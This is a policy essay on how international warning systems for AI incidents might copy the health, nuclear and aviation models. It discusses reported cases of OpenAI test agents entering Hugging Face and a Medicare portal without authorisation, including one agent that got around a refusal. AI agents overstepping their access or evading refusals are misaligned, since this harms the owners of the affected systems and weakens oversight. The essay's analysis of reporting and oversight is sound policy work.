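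OpenAI has since adopted deadlines. According to news reports quoted in a ministerial aide's email of 18 September, the company would publicly report incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. This is an improvement on 29 days of silence, but OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready, which was the problem in August. A developer that wants to understand an incident fully before disclosing it can always find more to investigate. The health rules deal with this by asking states for a first notice based on whatever information they have, followed by updates, and a rule for developers could easily do the same.

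### Would the breach have passed the health test?

A deadline only applies to events that officials recognise as reportable. Under the IHR, an event is reportable if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes, and those questions can be adapted to AI fairly easily.

The Medicare breach had no serious effect, so the answer to the first question is no. It was clearly unusual, since it was the first incident of its kind in Australia. The risk of spread to other countries is harder to judge. Services Australia could see one flaw in one old portal, and could reasonably have treated it as a local repair. OpenAI knew that its agents had also entered systems elsewhere, and by 18 September it had disclosed six more incidents overseas. With that information, the answer on spread is probably yes, which would make the breach reportable despite its "low" rating. The answer to the fourth question,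 about restrictions by other governments, could be yes or no.

So the result depends on facts that the developer had and the affected country didn't. In an outbreak, the country with the patients usually has the best evidence about the disease, but the best evidence about these agents was in OpenAI's records. Whoever applies a common test would need to see those records, or at least get quick answers from the company.

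The "low" rating may also have slowed things down inside the government. It fairly described the harm to Medicare but barely reflected the more worrying fact that an agent sent to look up statistics had met a refusal and got around it. A listing rule would avoid this problem. If states agreed that any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into an outside system must be reported, as a single case of smallpox must be, nobody would have to argue about severity first. The drawback is that the body receiving the reports would get many about trivial events and would need enough staff to find the important ones.

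Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything about the breach public "without mutual agreement". Health ministries have similar worries about outbreaks, and the IHR partly address them by keeping a first notification confidential. With a similar confidential channel, Australia could have warned other governments on 15 September and still decided for itself when to hold the press conference.

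### What could an outside body have asked?

WHO can act on newspaper stories and other unofficial reports, and then require the government concerned to respond within 24 hours. An AI body with the same power could have acted on the Hugging Face incident from 16 July, when the company disclosed it publicly, but would have had no reports of the Medicare incident to act on before September.

Nobody had yet identified the source, so the body would have had to work out whom to ask. It could have asked every government with a leading developer on its territory to have those companies check their logs. If the answers had come back within a day, OpenAI might have found its agents on 17 July instead of 20 July. That three-day gain is modest, and it may be optimistic, because a government could meet the 24-hour deadline just by acknowledging the request, which wouldn't have identified anyone.

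Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked one outside organisation, an official could have asked the more valuable question of what else they had entered. The official could have asked this on 21 July, 51 days before Australia got its email. OpenAI probably couldn't have answered straight away, given the number of runs it had to review, but the body could have asked again each week. An answer such as "we are still checking our records from June" would have been useful to other governments, because they could have started looking through their own logs.

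The Hugging Face disclosure led to the discovery of the Medicare breach, but only through a review that OpenAI ran by itself and on its own timetable, and nobody outside the company was entitled to ask about its progress. This is the best argument the two incidents provide for using unofficial reports.

### How much difference would a warning have made?

The flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open until 15 September, 89 days after the agent used it. OpenAI had known about it for at least 34 of those days. Anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the problem, so an earlier warning would have shortened the exposure considerably, though the portal held little worth stealing.

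These incidents are limited evidence, since both involved the same developer and both were minor. A serious incident, such as one that caused a power cut, might come to light much sooner because people would notice the effects. But they may not notice that an AI system was the cause, and a breach that does no visible damage can sit in a developer's records for two months, as this one did. An alert system would probably add the most when the effects or their cause are hard to see.

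The incidents are much better evidence for a duty on developers than for a duty on states. In the Medicare case, a rule requiring OpenAI to tell the affected government within 24 hours of documenting the breach would have saved about four weeks. The deadlines on states would have saved 11 days at most. The two rules complement each other. A company can't be expected to know which other governments need a warning, and the duty on states achieves very little if the company stays silent.

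Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has instead stressed liability. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he says of the Hugging Face incident "that is the responsibility of the OpenAI management ...", and that developers can slow down whenever they want to. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent such incidents, but it may also give their lawyers a reason to delay reporting them. A government that wants both prevention and prompt reporting would need to protect reports made quickly and in good faith, as Cormann suggested for his response centre.

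### Should companies report straight to an international body?

The open letter that Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published on 13 October was the most direct response to OpenAI's silence. The signatories want developers to report to an international body whenever an AI system breaks out of its containment, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, which describes the letter when it had fewer signatures. Developers would not have to wait for their governments to pass the news on.

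It is less clear whether the body could issue a warning in time. Its registry of incidents would help engineers learn from one another's mistakes over months and years. To have helped Australia in August, the body would also have needed a reporting deadline for companies and a duty to alert the affected country at once. Without those, OpenAI could have complied by filing a thorough report in September.

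The signatories put at least as much weight on prevention. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says they want developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks at first and put them under independent oversight, because voluntary commitments are not enough. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, thinks isolating the test environment from the internet could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible for a test of cyber skills, which developers can run on a closed network. Isolation would be harder for the Medicare agent, which had to look things up online, so the developer would have had to limit what it could do on the internet instead.

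The letter's supporters don't seem to have taken their idea from health. Walsh compares the proposal to independent investigations of aviation accidents, which let the whole industry learn from one crash. That comparison works well for the registry but less well for an urgent alert, because investigations usually start after the harm has happened.

A plan that Tony Yang proposed in the same autumn resembles the IHR more closely. It includes a shared list of reportable events, like the IHR's list of diseases that countries must always report, and a neutral hub to receive the reports, perhaps in Singapore. If the list included unauthorised access by an AI agent, both of the summer's incidents would have been reportable, regardless of Services Australia's "low" rating.

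Singapore is a sensible candidate for the hub. It has an AI safety institute and works with both the United States and China, so reporting there would look less like reporting to a rival. But putting the hub in a neutral country wouldn't oblige anyone to use it. If only governments could report, the hub would have learned of the Medicare case in mid-September at the earliest. If developers could report directly, it might have learned of the case in August, provided that American law required OpenAI to report or at least let it do so safely. A hub that accepted reports from victims as well would have learned of the Hugging Face case by 16 July.

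### Governments telling governments

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. The leaders refer to recent cases in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to real systems. The office of Anthony Albanese, the Australian signatory, had learned of the Medicare breach two days before the launch, and he announced it three days after the launch.

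The leaders ask developers for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents with each other. The call doesn't appear to settle what makes an incident serious, how soon a government must report it, or how the government would learn of it. The last question matters most after the Medicare incident, because a government that had joined such a system in August would have had nothing to share.

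The leaders also want UN member states to explore a new institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. This tripwire is more ambitious than the one in the Venice statement because crossing it would lead to an international meeting. Neither of the summer's incidents would necessarily have set it off, since an agent can break into an old portal without reaching a new level of capability. The institution would also need to be able to call a meeting about an incident.

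Hindustan Times' account of the call includes no comparison with health. An earlier appeal, the only recent one here that mentions disease, does so in passing. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy supports a global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and collective response. He lists infectious disease alongside ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats on which rival states have worked together. This supports cooperation in general but doesn't favour the health rules over those for the other threats.

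The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22. Without the first two, any system for sharing reports would have a serious problem, because it would have to rely on other countries to learn about incidents at American and Chinese companies. Even the leaders who signed may find it hard to bind their countries. Canada and Germany both rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, although several of the countries that rejected them were only waiting for their parliaments to act.

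#### The US–China channel

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed on an "incident line" between the United States and China during talks on 20 September, and Presidents Trump and Xi confirmed it in Washington a few days later. The White House describes it as a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). Neither side has presented it as an adaptation of the health rules. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, AFP's preview of the next summit in The Straits Times, calls it a "crisis hotline", which suggests a military comparison.

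In a speech on 10 November, Bessent explained that the US and Chinese governments would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One aim is to prevent misunderstandings. In the AFP article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it isn't clear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

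The Hugging Face timeline shows how hard this could be even with a working telephone line. OpenAI itself didn't know until 20 July that its agents were responsible. If they had attacked a Chinese power company from 11 to 13 July, an American official who answered a call from Beijing on 14 July could have said only that the US government hadn't ordered an attack, and a government that had ordered one would say the same. The official would need technical evidence from the developer within hours to be convincing. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting at least as much as a multilateral system does.

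It also leaves everyone else out. Australia isn't on the line, so neither government would have had to tell it about Medicare.

The two governments still have to agree on what the channel is for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by AFP, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the channel. Bessent said in September that he wanted to discuss protocols so that both governments could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and criminal hackers.

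Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints a fuller agenda from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The agenda draws on conversations with people involved in the talks and sets out three topics for the next round. The governments would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Finally, they would bring more countries into the discussion.

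This is close to a list of what the health rules had to settle, although Yuyuan Tantian doesn't mention them. The part about failing to report goes further than the IHR, which have no sanctions. The account also argues that without reporting, nobody builds up a record of cases, which makes it hard to see how the risks are changing. One of its interviewees, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, said that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first in building trust and a framework. California has some basis for this, since it is home to OpenAI and already collects some incident reports, but a state government would have trouble giving China the assurance that LaRoche has in mind.

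### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) treats this as the main result on AI and doesn't mention the incident channel. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both statements are compatible with a warning system, but neither specifies when one government must contact the other.

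Relations were friendly in public but otherwise tense. The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Officials who see the other country's models as a threat may be reluctant to share details of a weakness in their own.

APEC as a whole did little. In a 23-point text, the leaders of its 21 economies only commended the forum's efforts to advance discussions on AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed any form of globalist regulation that could control or restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also said that governments had to be careful with its bad elements. A duty to warn other countries doesn't restrain anyone from building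 a model, so he could in principle accept such a duty. A proposal that combines warnings with limits on development, as the Venice statement does, would presumably meet much more opposition.

The two governments set their second AI exchange for 27 November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that He and Bessent's teams were preparing it through the existing trade consultations. Using those consultations gives the talks regular meetings and senior officials, but it also ties them to tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could delay work on the channel. Three days before the meeting, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed a different topic for the agenda, arguing in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

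Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may prefer to show progress on something easy, such as farm goods, before turning to AI. Within AI, a list of contacts and a short definition of an incident would be among the easier things to agree on, and would be worth having even if the rest took years.

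The UN moves more slowly. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the 21 September call and said that member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore the proposed institution. The natural place to discuss the proposal is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all 193 member states that first met in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum's next session is due in New York in May 2027 and is the only further meeting it currently has a mandate to hold.

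In the consultations before the UN's Geneva session, governments ranked help with building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An alert system could serve both aims if it paid for things like round-the-clock contact points and staff who can check a report quickly. Money alone may not be enough, though. Services Australia's security centre operates day and night, but it didn't begin to validate OpenAI's report until the Monday.

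China has meanwhile been building an alternative. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. If it started collecting incident reports while the signatories of the September call set up their own system, a developer or government with urgent news would have to choose between them or tell both.

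## How closely do the proposals copy the health model, and does it suit AI?

The proposals for AI emergencies take much less from the International Health Regulations (IHR) than their vocabulary suggests. The table compares seven of the proposals with the seven parts of the IHR. One is a research paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The others are the Venice statement, Truby's playbook, the study by Chatham House (2026), Tony Yang's plan for a shared list of reportable events and a neutral hub, the call by 22 political leaders in September 2026 and the scientists' letter of October 2026.

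"Health" means the proposal names the health system as its model for that part. "Similar" means the proposal has something comparable but doesn't credit the health system, and a dash means it has no clear counterpart.

| Proposal | Duty to notify | Common test | Contact points | Unofficial reports | Emergency declaration | Response | National capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | Similar | – | – | – | – | Similar | Similar |
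| Truby | Similar | Similar | Similar | – | Health | Health | Similar |
| Chatham House | – | Similar | – | – | Similar | Health | Similar |
| Gomez and colleagues | – | Health | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yang | Health | Health | Similar | – | – | – | – |
| Leaders' call | Similar | – | – | – | Similar | – | Similar |
| Scientists' letter | Similar | Similar | – | – | – | – | – |

Only six of the table's 49 cells are marked "Health". Even Truby, who mentions the IHR before any other precedent, credits them only with the emergency declaration and the coordinated action that follows. He bases quick notification and contact points on nuclear and cybercrime treaties. Chatham House borrows WHO's use of expert teams. Yang bases his argument on a similarity between AI and disease, so his duty to report and his list of reportable events count as taken from health.

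Some of the cells marked "Similar" overstate the resemblance. The leaders want governments to meet when an AI system crosses a capability threshold, which is only loosely like declaring an emergency. The test in the scientists' letter covers only one type of event, a system breaking out of its containment.

Five proposals include some duty to notify, and five include a test or list of what to report. These are the obvious parts to copy, since a warning system needs someone to report and a rule about when. None of the seven clearly gives an international body WHO's power to follow up a leak or a newspaper story and require the government concerned to answer. This is a serious omission, since an outside body could have used that power to get answers about OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack. The omission may be deliberate, because a government willing to send reports might not want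 to answer questions about a newspaper story.

### The smallpox rule, tried on AI

Under the IHR's always-notify list, countries must report even one case of smallpox, however mild. Gomez and colleagues adapted the list for AI and tested it, along with their other criteria, on ten incidents. They say nobody had tested such criteria on real AI incidents before.

Their version of the list has three items: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it), and the developer's loss of control over a system. Any of these would go straight to the international level, even if no one had been harmed.

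Existing laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage results. Nearly all of the EU AI Act's categories of serious incident also require actual harm. But a developer can detect that somebody has copied its weights without ever learning what they did with them, so these laws make the duty to report depend on information the developer may not have.

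In the test, five of the ten incidents were classified as needing international coordination, two as needing only an alert, and three as needing no international response. The criteria worked reliably on incidents with a clear start, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well on others. For example, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin was classified as needing no international response, perhaps because it was unclear what the AI had contributed.

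This is a small test, and the same people designed the criteria and chose the incidents. Still, the smallpox rule seems to transfer fairly well to AI. The Medicare breach might well have counted as a loss of control, regardless of its severity rating.

### Does AI behave like a pathogen?

Yang's case for an outbreak-style alarm rests on three claims about AI: the danger can arise anywhere, it spreads through networks that no government controls, and bystanders often see it first. All three are true of many outbreaks but less reliably true of AI.

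A new virus can appear in almost any country, including one with no working laboratory, but the most advanced AI models come from very few places. Chatham House describes the companies that build them, and those that supply the chips and computing power, as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. The number is growing, though. A *Foreign Policy* article, which the Iranian agency Mehr News summarises in Persian, says powerful models are under development in France, India and Japan, and that open Chinese models could give many more people advanced capabilities if they have the computing power to run them.

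So Yang's claim about origins is partly true today and will probably become truer. For now, an AI warning system with two members could cover most of the likely sources of a frontier incident, which the health system never could. But because those sources are so concentrated, the system would fail if either of the two stayed out.

The claim about networks is true in the sense that private companies run most of them. But unlike a virus, an AI system can often be switched off. A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect one that runs on rented servers, once someone has identified the data centre. Only a model that people have downloaded and copied spreads in anything like the way Yang has in mind.

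The *Foreign Policy* article gives a case that falls between these. An AI agent running in a data centre in the Gulf attacks a French company, which can see only that a powerful intrusion is coming from someone else's servers. The French government must quickly decide whether it faces criminals, an AI test gone wrong or a foreign intelligence operation. A mistake could lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, likewise warns that AI makes it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack.

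The sender of an AI warning has to reassure the recipient about its intentions. Health ministries seldom have to do this when they report a disease, because few governments treat an outbreak in a neighboring country as an act of war.

The evidence on bystanders is mixed. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, but nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. Bystanders are probably much more likely to notice an incident first when it disrupts something they use than when an agent quietly copies files.

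Yang's conclusion doesn't depend on all of this being true. A warning system is worth having whenever one party knows about a danger and another could protect itself if told. That was the situation in August 2026, even though the danger came from one identifiable company in California.

### Objections to copying the health rules

Unlike an outbreak, an AI agent usually has a developer with detailed logs, which is a good reason to add companies to the health model. The Medicare dates also support requiring developers to report. But these reports would be a poor substitute for notifications between states, because a company that discovers a problem may not know which countries to warn, and it may not want to warn them. Chatham House says that developers have strong commercial incentives to withhold information about what their systems can do, and strong security incentives not to disclose vulnerabilities.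 Regulators mostly can't check for themselves and rely on what developers tell them.

Disclosing an AI incident could also help a rival. If the United States told China that an American agent had broken into a well-defended server, Chinese officials would learn something about what American models can do. A country reveals much less when it reports Ebola. The best reply is that the first notice can be short and confidential, and that developers already advertise most of their models' capabilities. This reply works for public models but is weaker for internal ones like the Medicare agent, whose capabilities developers want to keep secret.

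The health rules also allow governments up to 72 hours to send a warning. A government that took the full 72 hours would have sent its warning about the Hugging Face attack at about the time the attack ended. A warning that slow would have been useless against something as fast as WannaCry.

The deadlines are maximums, though, and some AI incidents unfold over months, as the Medicare breach did. An AI agreement could keep the health deadlines for explaining what happened and set a much shorter one for sharing the technical details that other countries need to defend themselves. China's cybersecurity deadlines suggest that this is possible.

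Nobody can recall a virus, or an AI model once its weights are public. The comparison with disease therefore works best here, although this is sometimes given as a reason that AI needs different rules. Health officials respond to a virus by finding cases and protecting people who might be exposed. After a dangerous model leaks, governments could similarly warn likely targets, get them to repair the flaws that the model exploits, and ask data centres to watch for copies. The comparison is weaker because people modify downloaded models on purpose, whereas viruses mutate but nobody is usually trying to make them worse, and because there is no equivalent of a population becoming immune.

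### Harms with no first case

All these objections depend on there being an event to report. Gomez and colleagues found that some AI harms have no such event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would justify an international alert, and the problem has no start date.

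Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions". Because they are always present in many countries, an alarm designed for events either never goes off for them or never stops. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit. The alarm would go off when a harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

The AI proposals could have taken the idea of comparing events with an expected level from the health model instead of from banking. Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) already asks countries to detect illness or death above the level expected for that time and place. A hundred cases of flu may be normal in January, for example, but could be worth following up in July. This is probably the most useful part of the health model that the AI proposals haven't borrowed.

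To copy the health model, governments would need to know how often AI incidents normally occur. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that databases of AI incidents can't measure risk because they lack figures for how many of the relevant systems are in use and what share of incidents anyone reports. If reports of deepfakes double, that might mean twice as much harm, twice as many users or just a newspaper campaign that encouraged victims to come forward.

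Abraham and colleagues suggest a way to work with poor data, as epidemiologists often must. A panel of specialists would combine incident reports with their own knowledge to judge which of six phases a type of incident had reached. Abraham's team tried this on self-driving cars and deepfakes. Specialists can probably do it well for cars, because a lot of data on them already exists. It would be harder for psychological harm, because the companies that hold the data measure different things, whereas doctors in different countries agree on what measles is. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic looks for conversations that could seriously disempower the user.

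### How well has the health system worked?

The health model has a mixed record even on the threats it was designed for. Patel and George, in *Updating the International Health Regulations*, describe it as widely accepted that WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency too late. They attribute the delay partly to weak national capacities, an unclear decision test, and the lack of any formal warning below a full emergency.

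Many governments then did little with the declaration. Former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which assessed how the world had handled COVID-19. In *No Time to Gamble* (2024), they say that many officials misread "PHEIC" as a bureaucratic acronym rather than a call to action. They want WHO to teach governments and the public what each type of alert requires them to do.

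An AI emergency declaration could fail for the same reason. If it reaches a power company as three pages of legal language, the engineers on duty may not realise that they should disconnect anything. Officials could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what each recipient should do and putting those instructions at the top of the message. They could also use a middle level, like the "alert" that Gomez and colleagues propose for incidents that call for shared information or technical help but not a coordinated response.

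Regional bodies can also help fill the gap. In August 2024, the African Union's health agency declared mpox an emergency a day before WHO did. A group of Asian governments with a shared AI hotline could warn its members while a UN coordinator was still consulting.

#### Telephones that nobody answers

The IHR's minimum capacities are a good idea, but many countries couldn't afford to build them. Patel and George report that only 64 of WHO's 194 member states had met them in 2014, and attribute this mainly to a lack of money rather than a lack of interest. Donors spent $374 million of their development aid on pandemic preparedness in 2019. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf put the extra international funding needed at $10–15 billion a year.

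Basic AI preparedness should cost much less than health preparedness, because a contact office and a few security specialists are cheaper than a national network of laboratories. But it would compete for money in the same way, and finance ministers can postpone spending on an emergency that hasn't happened. An agreement that required countries to build AI capacities without funding them in poorer countries would probably repeat the health system's experience.

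Governments also have trouble finding out which countries are prepared. In 2021, the panel asked WHO to develop new benchmarks and a universal system of peer review (The Independent Panel, 2025). Three years later, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf still found large uncertainties about national readiness, because countries mostly report on themselves. Some of this uncertainty would be easy to avoid in AI preparedness. Twice a year, an international body could call every contact point at three in the morning and publish a list of those that answered. The hour would be realistic, since OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived at about that time of night.

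#### Reasons to keep quiet

Outbreaks are still reported late. Think Global Health lists H3N8 avian flu and the Marburg virus among the cases since COVID-19. Farmers, like governments, have a reason to delay, because they may lose their flock if they report sick birds. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf therefore want disease surveillance to come with protection against lost income.

A developer that reports a dangerous fault and suspends its best model loses customers to competitors that may have the same fault. Few taxpayers would want to compensate OpenAI for those losses. A regulator could instead require every developer to check for the fault at once, so that the company that reported it doesn't suffer alone. The first report would still have to be confidential, or customers would leave before the checks were finished.

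#### The United States leaves

The United States has left WHO and rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR, but its absence would damage an AI agreement much more. WHO can still track Ebola in Ituri without American membership, though with less money. An AI warning system without the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based would miss many of the incidents it was supposed to report.

The United States seems to object more to international organisations than to warnings. It agreed on an incident line with China in the same week that it did not join the leaders' call. This suggests starting with promises between governments and leaving a central body until later, even though the health model needs a central body to work for small countries.

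Some researchers have argued, in a piece carried by the news service EurekAlert!, that recent US decisions, including withdrawing from WHO and cutting disease programmes, meet the criteria for a PHEIC. They acknowledge that WHO has never declared an emergency over one country's political actions. They may be right that the decisions increase the risk of disease, but a government that reads their argument will want a narrow definition of an AI emergency, in case somebody later argues that repealing an AI safety law counts as one.

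### A warning convention like the one after Chernobyl

The first sign of the Chernobyl disaster outside the Soviet Union came in 1986, when radiation detectors went off at a Swedish nuclear plant and the staff worked out that the contamination was coming from abroad. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, but the Soviet media published only a brief report and the government played the accident down, so other European governments lost valuable time.

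Within months of the Chernobyl accident, the United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed a convention that obliges them to warn countries at risk from a nuclear accident. The *Foreign Policy* article summarised by Mehr News proposes a similar arrangement for AI that would also cover AI developers, and companies that rent out computing power. After a cross-border incident, each party would name a person responsible for handling it and give the victims the technical information they need.

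This nuclear model has some advantages over the health rules. It is short, nobody has to declare anything or wait for a committee, and, most importantly, two hostile superpowers signed it. According to Chatham House, Chernobyl overcame the Cold War tensions that had blocked binding rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed as a place to negotiate them.

The nuclear model also has weaknesses that matter for AI. Officials can tell roughly from the wind whom to warn after a nuclear accident, but an AI incident may threaten every country that uses the same software, and the government that knows about the incident may have no list of those countries. WHO solves this problem by receiving the report and passing it on. Radiation also reaches other countries' detectors whether or not anyone reports it, so a government gains little by hiding a nuclear accident for long.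 An AI incident may be easier to hide, because an AI agent can break into a foreign computer without setting off any alarm.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes a different version of the nuclear idea. National AI safety institutes, including China's, would exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders. The major economies would also sign notification agreements requiring a government that receives a warning to respond as far as its own laws allow.

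The example behind the proposal is Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, which began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour in December 2025. The images showed real people who hadn't consented, and some showed children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the offices of X, the social network where Grok runs. xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in places where they are illegal.

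Governments heard about Grok quickly and responded within days, but they did not respond jointly, so a faster warning would have changed very little. The duty to respond would have been more useful, since it would have required every signatory to take some action. The health rules contain no duty as strong. Such a duty might also make the agreement harder to sign, since governments disagree about how far to regulate what a chatbot produces.

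### Investigation without blame

WHO's alert system is better at establishing that something is happening than at explaining why, and states never settled where COVID-19 came from. Aviation is better at finding causes. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, investigators must look into near misses as well as crashes, and they do so without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note. This helps investigators because people are more likely to explain what they did if they expect to keep their jobs.

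AI incidents suit aviation-style investigation because software can record everything it does in detail. METR published its reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks afterwards. An aviation-style rule would legally require such investigations. If the rule covered affected countries, Australia would have had a right to take part in an inquiry into the Medicare breach, or at least to see the results.

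Speed would still be a problem. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so the lessons from a crash stay useful even if the investigation takes two years. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a two-year investigation might end after the model had gone out of use, although its lessons about how companies isolate and monitor their tests would last longer.

No-blame investigations are also hard to reconcile with the US treasury secretary's view that company management is responsible for what its agents do. Governments could have one team look for causes and leave liability to the courts, but a company's lawyers would want to know whether the courts could use the team's findings.

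### An inspection agency for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the India summit in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to Just Security. Before anything goes wrong, such an agency could check what developers and governments say. The health system relies mostly on self-assessment and does very little checking of this kind. Inspectors who already knew what safeguards OpenAI used for its internal agents might have asked why some agents could reach the internet without the protections of its public models.

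A *Foreign Affairs* essay, reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika, explains why it is difficult to compare AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear material is much easier to track and account for than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most AI and work faster than governments can regulate them. The essay also objects that people who use the analogy view nuclear governance too favourably, when its success is still disputed.

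Just Security's contributors support an inspection agency in the long run but don't want to wait for one, because states took a long time to set up and ratify the IAEA. An agency would also need a lot of money and expertise. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Inspectors who can't understand a model would have to accept the developer's explanation of it, as regulators often do now.

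The best reply is that inspectors could concentrate on hardware. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips in a big data centre, which is hard to hide. The Venice statement, which Gardels reprints, suggests checks built into AI chips as one way to verify states' claims about their training runs. Inspecting hardware could work fairly well for finding out who is training a powerful new model. It would do much less about stolen weights or a runaway agent, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and anyone can rent that many.
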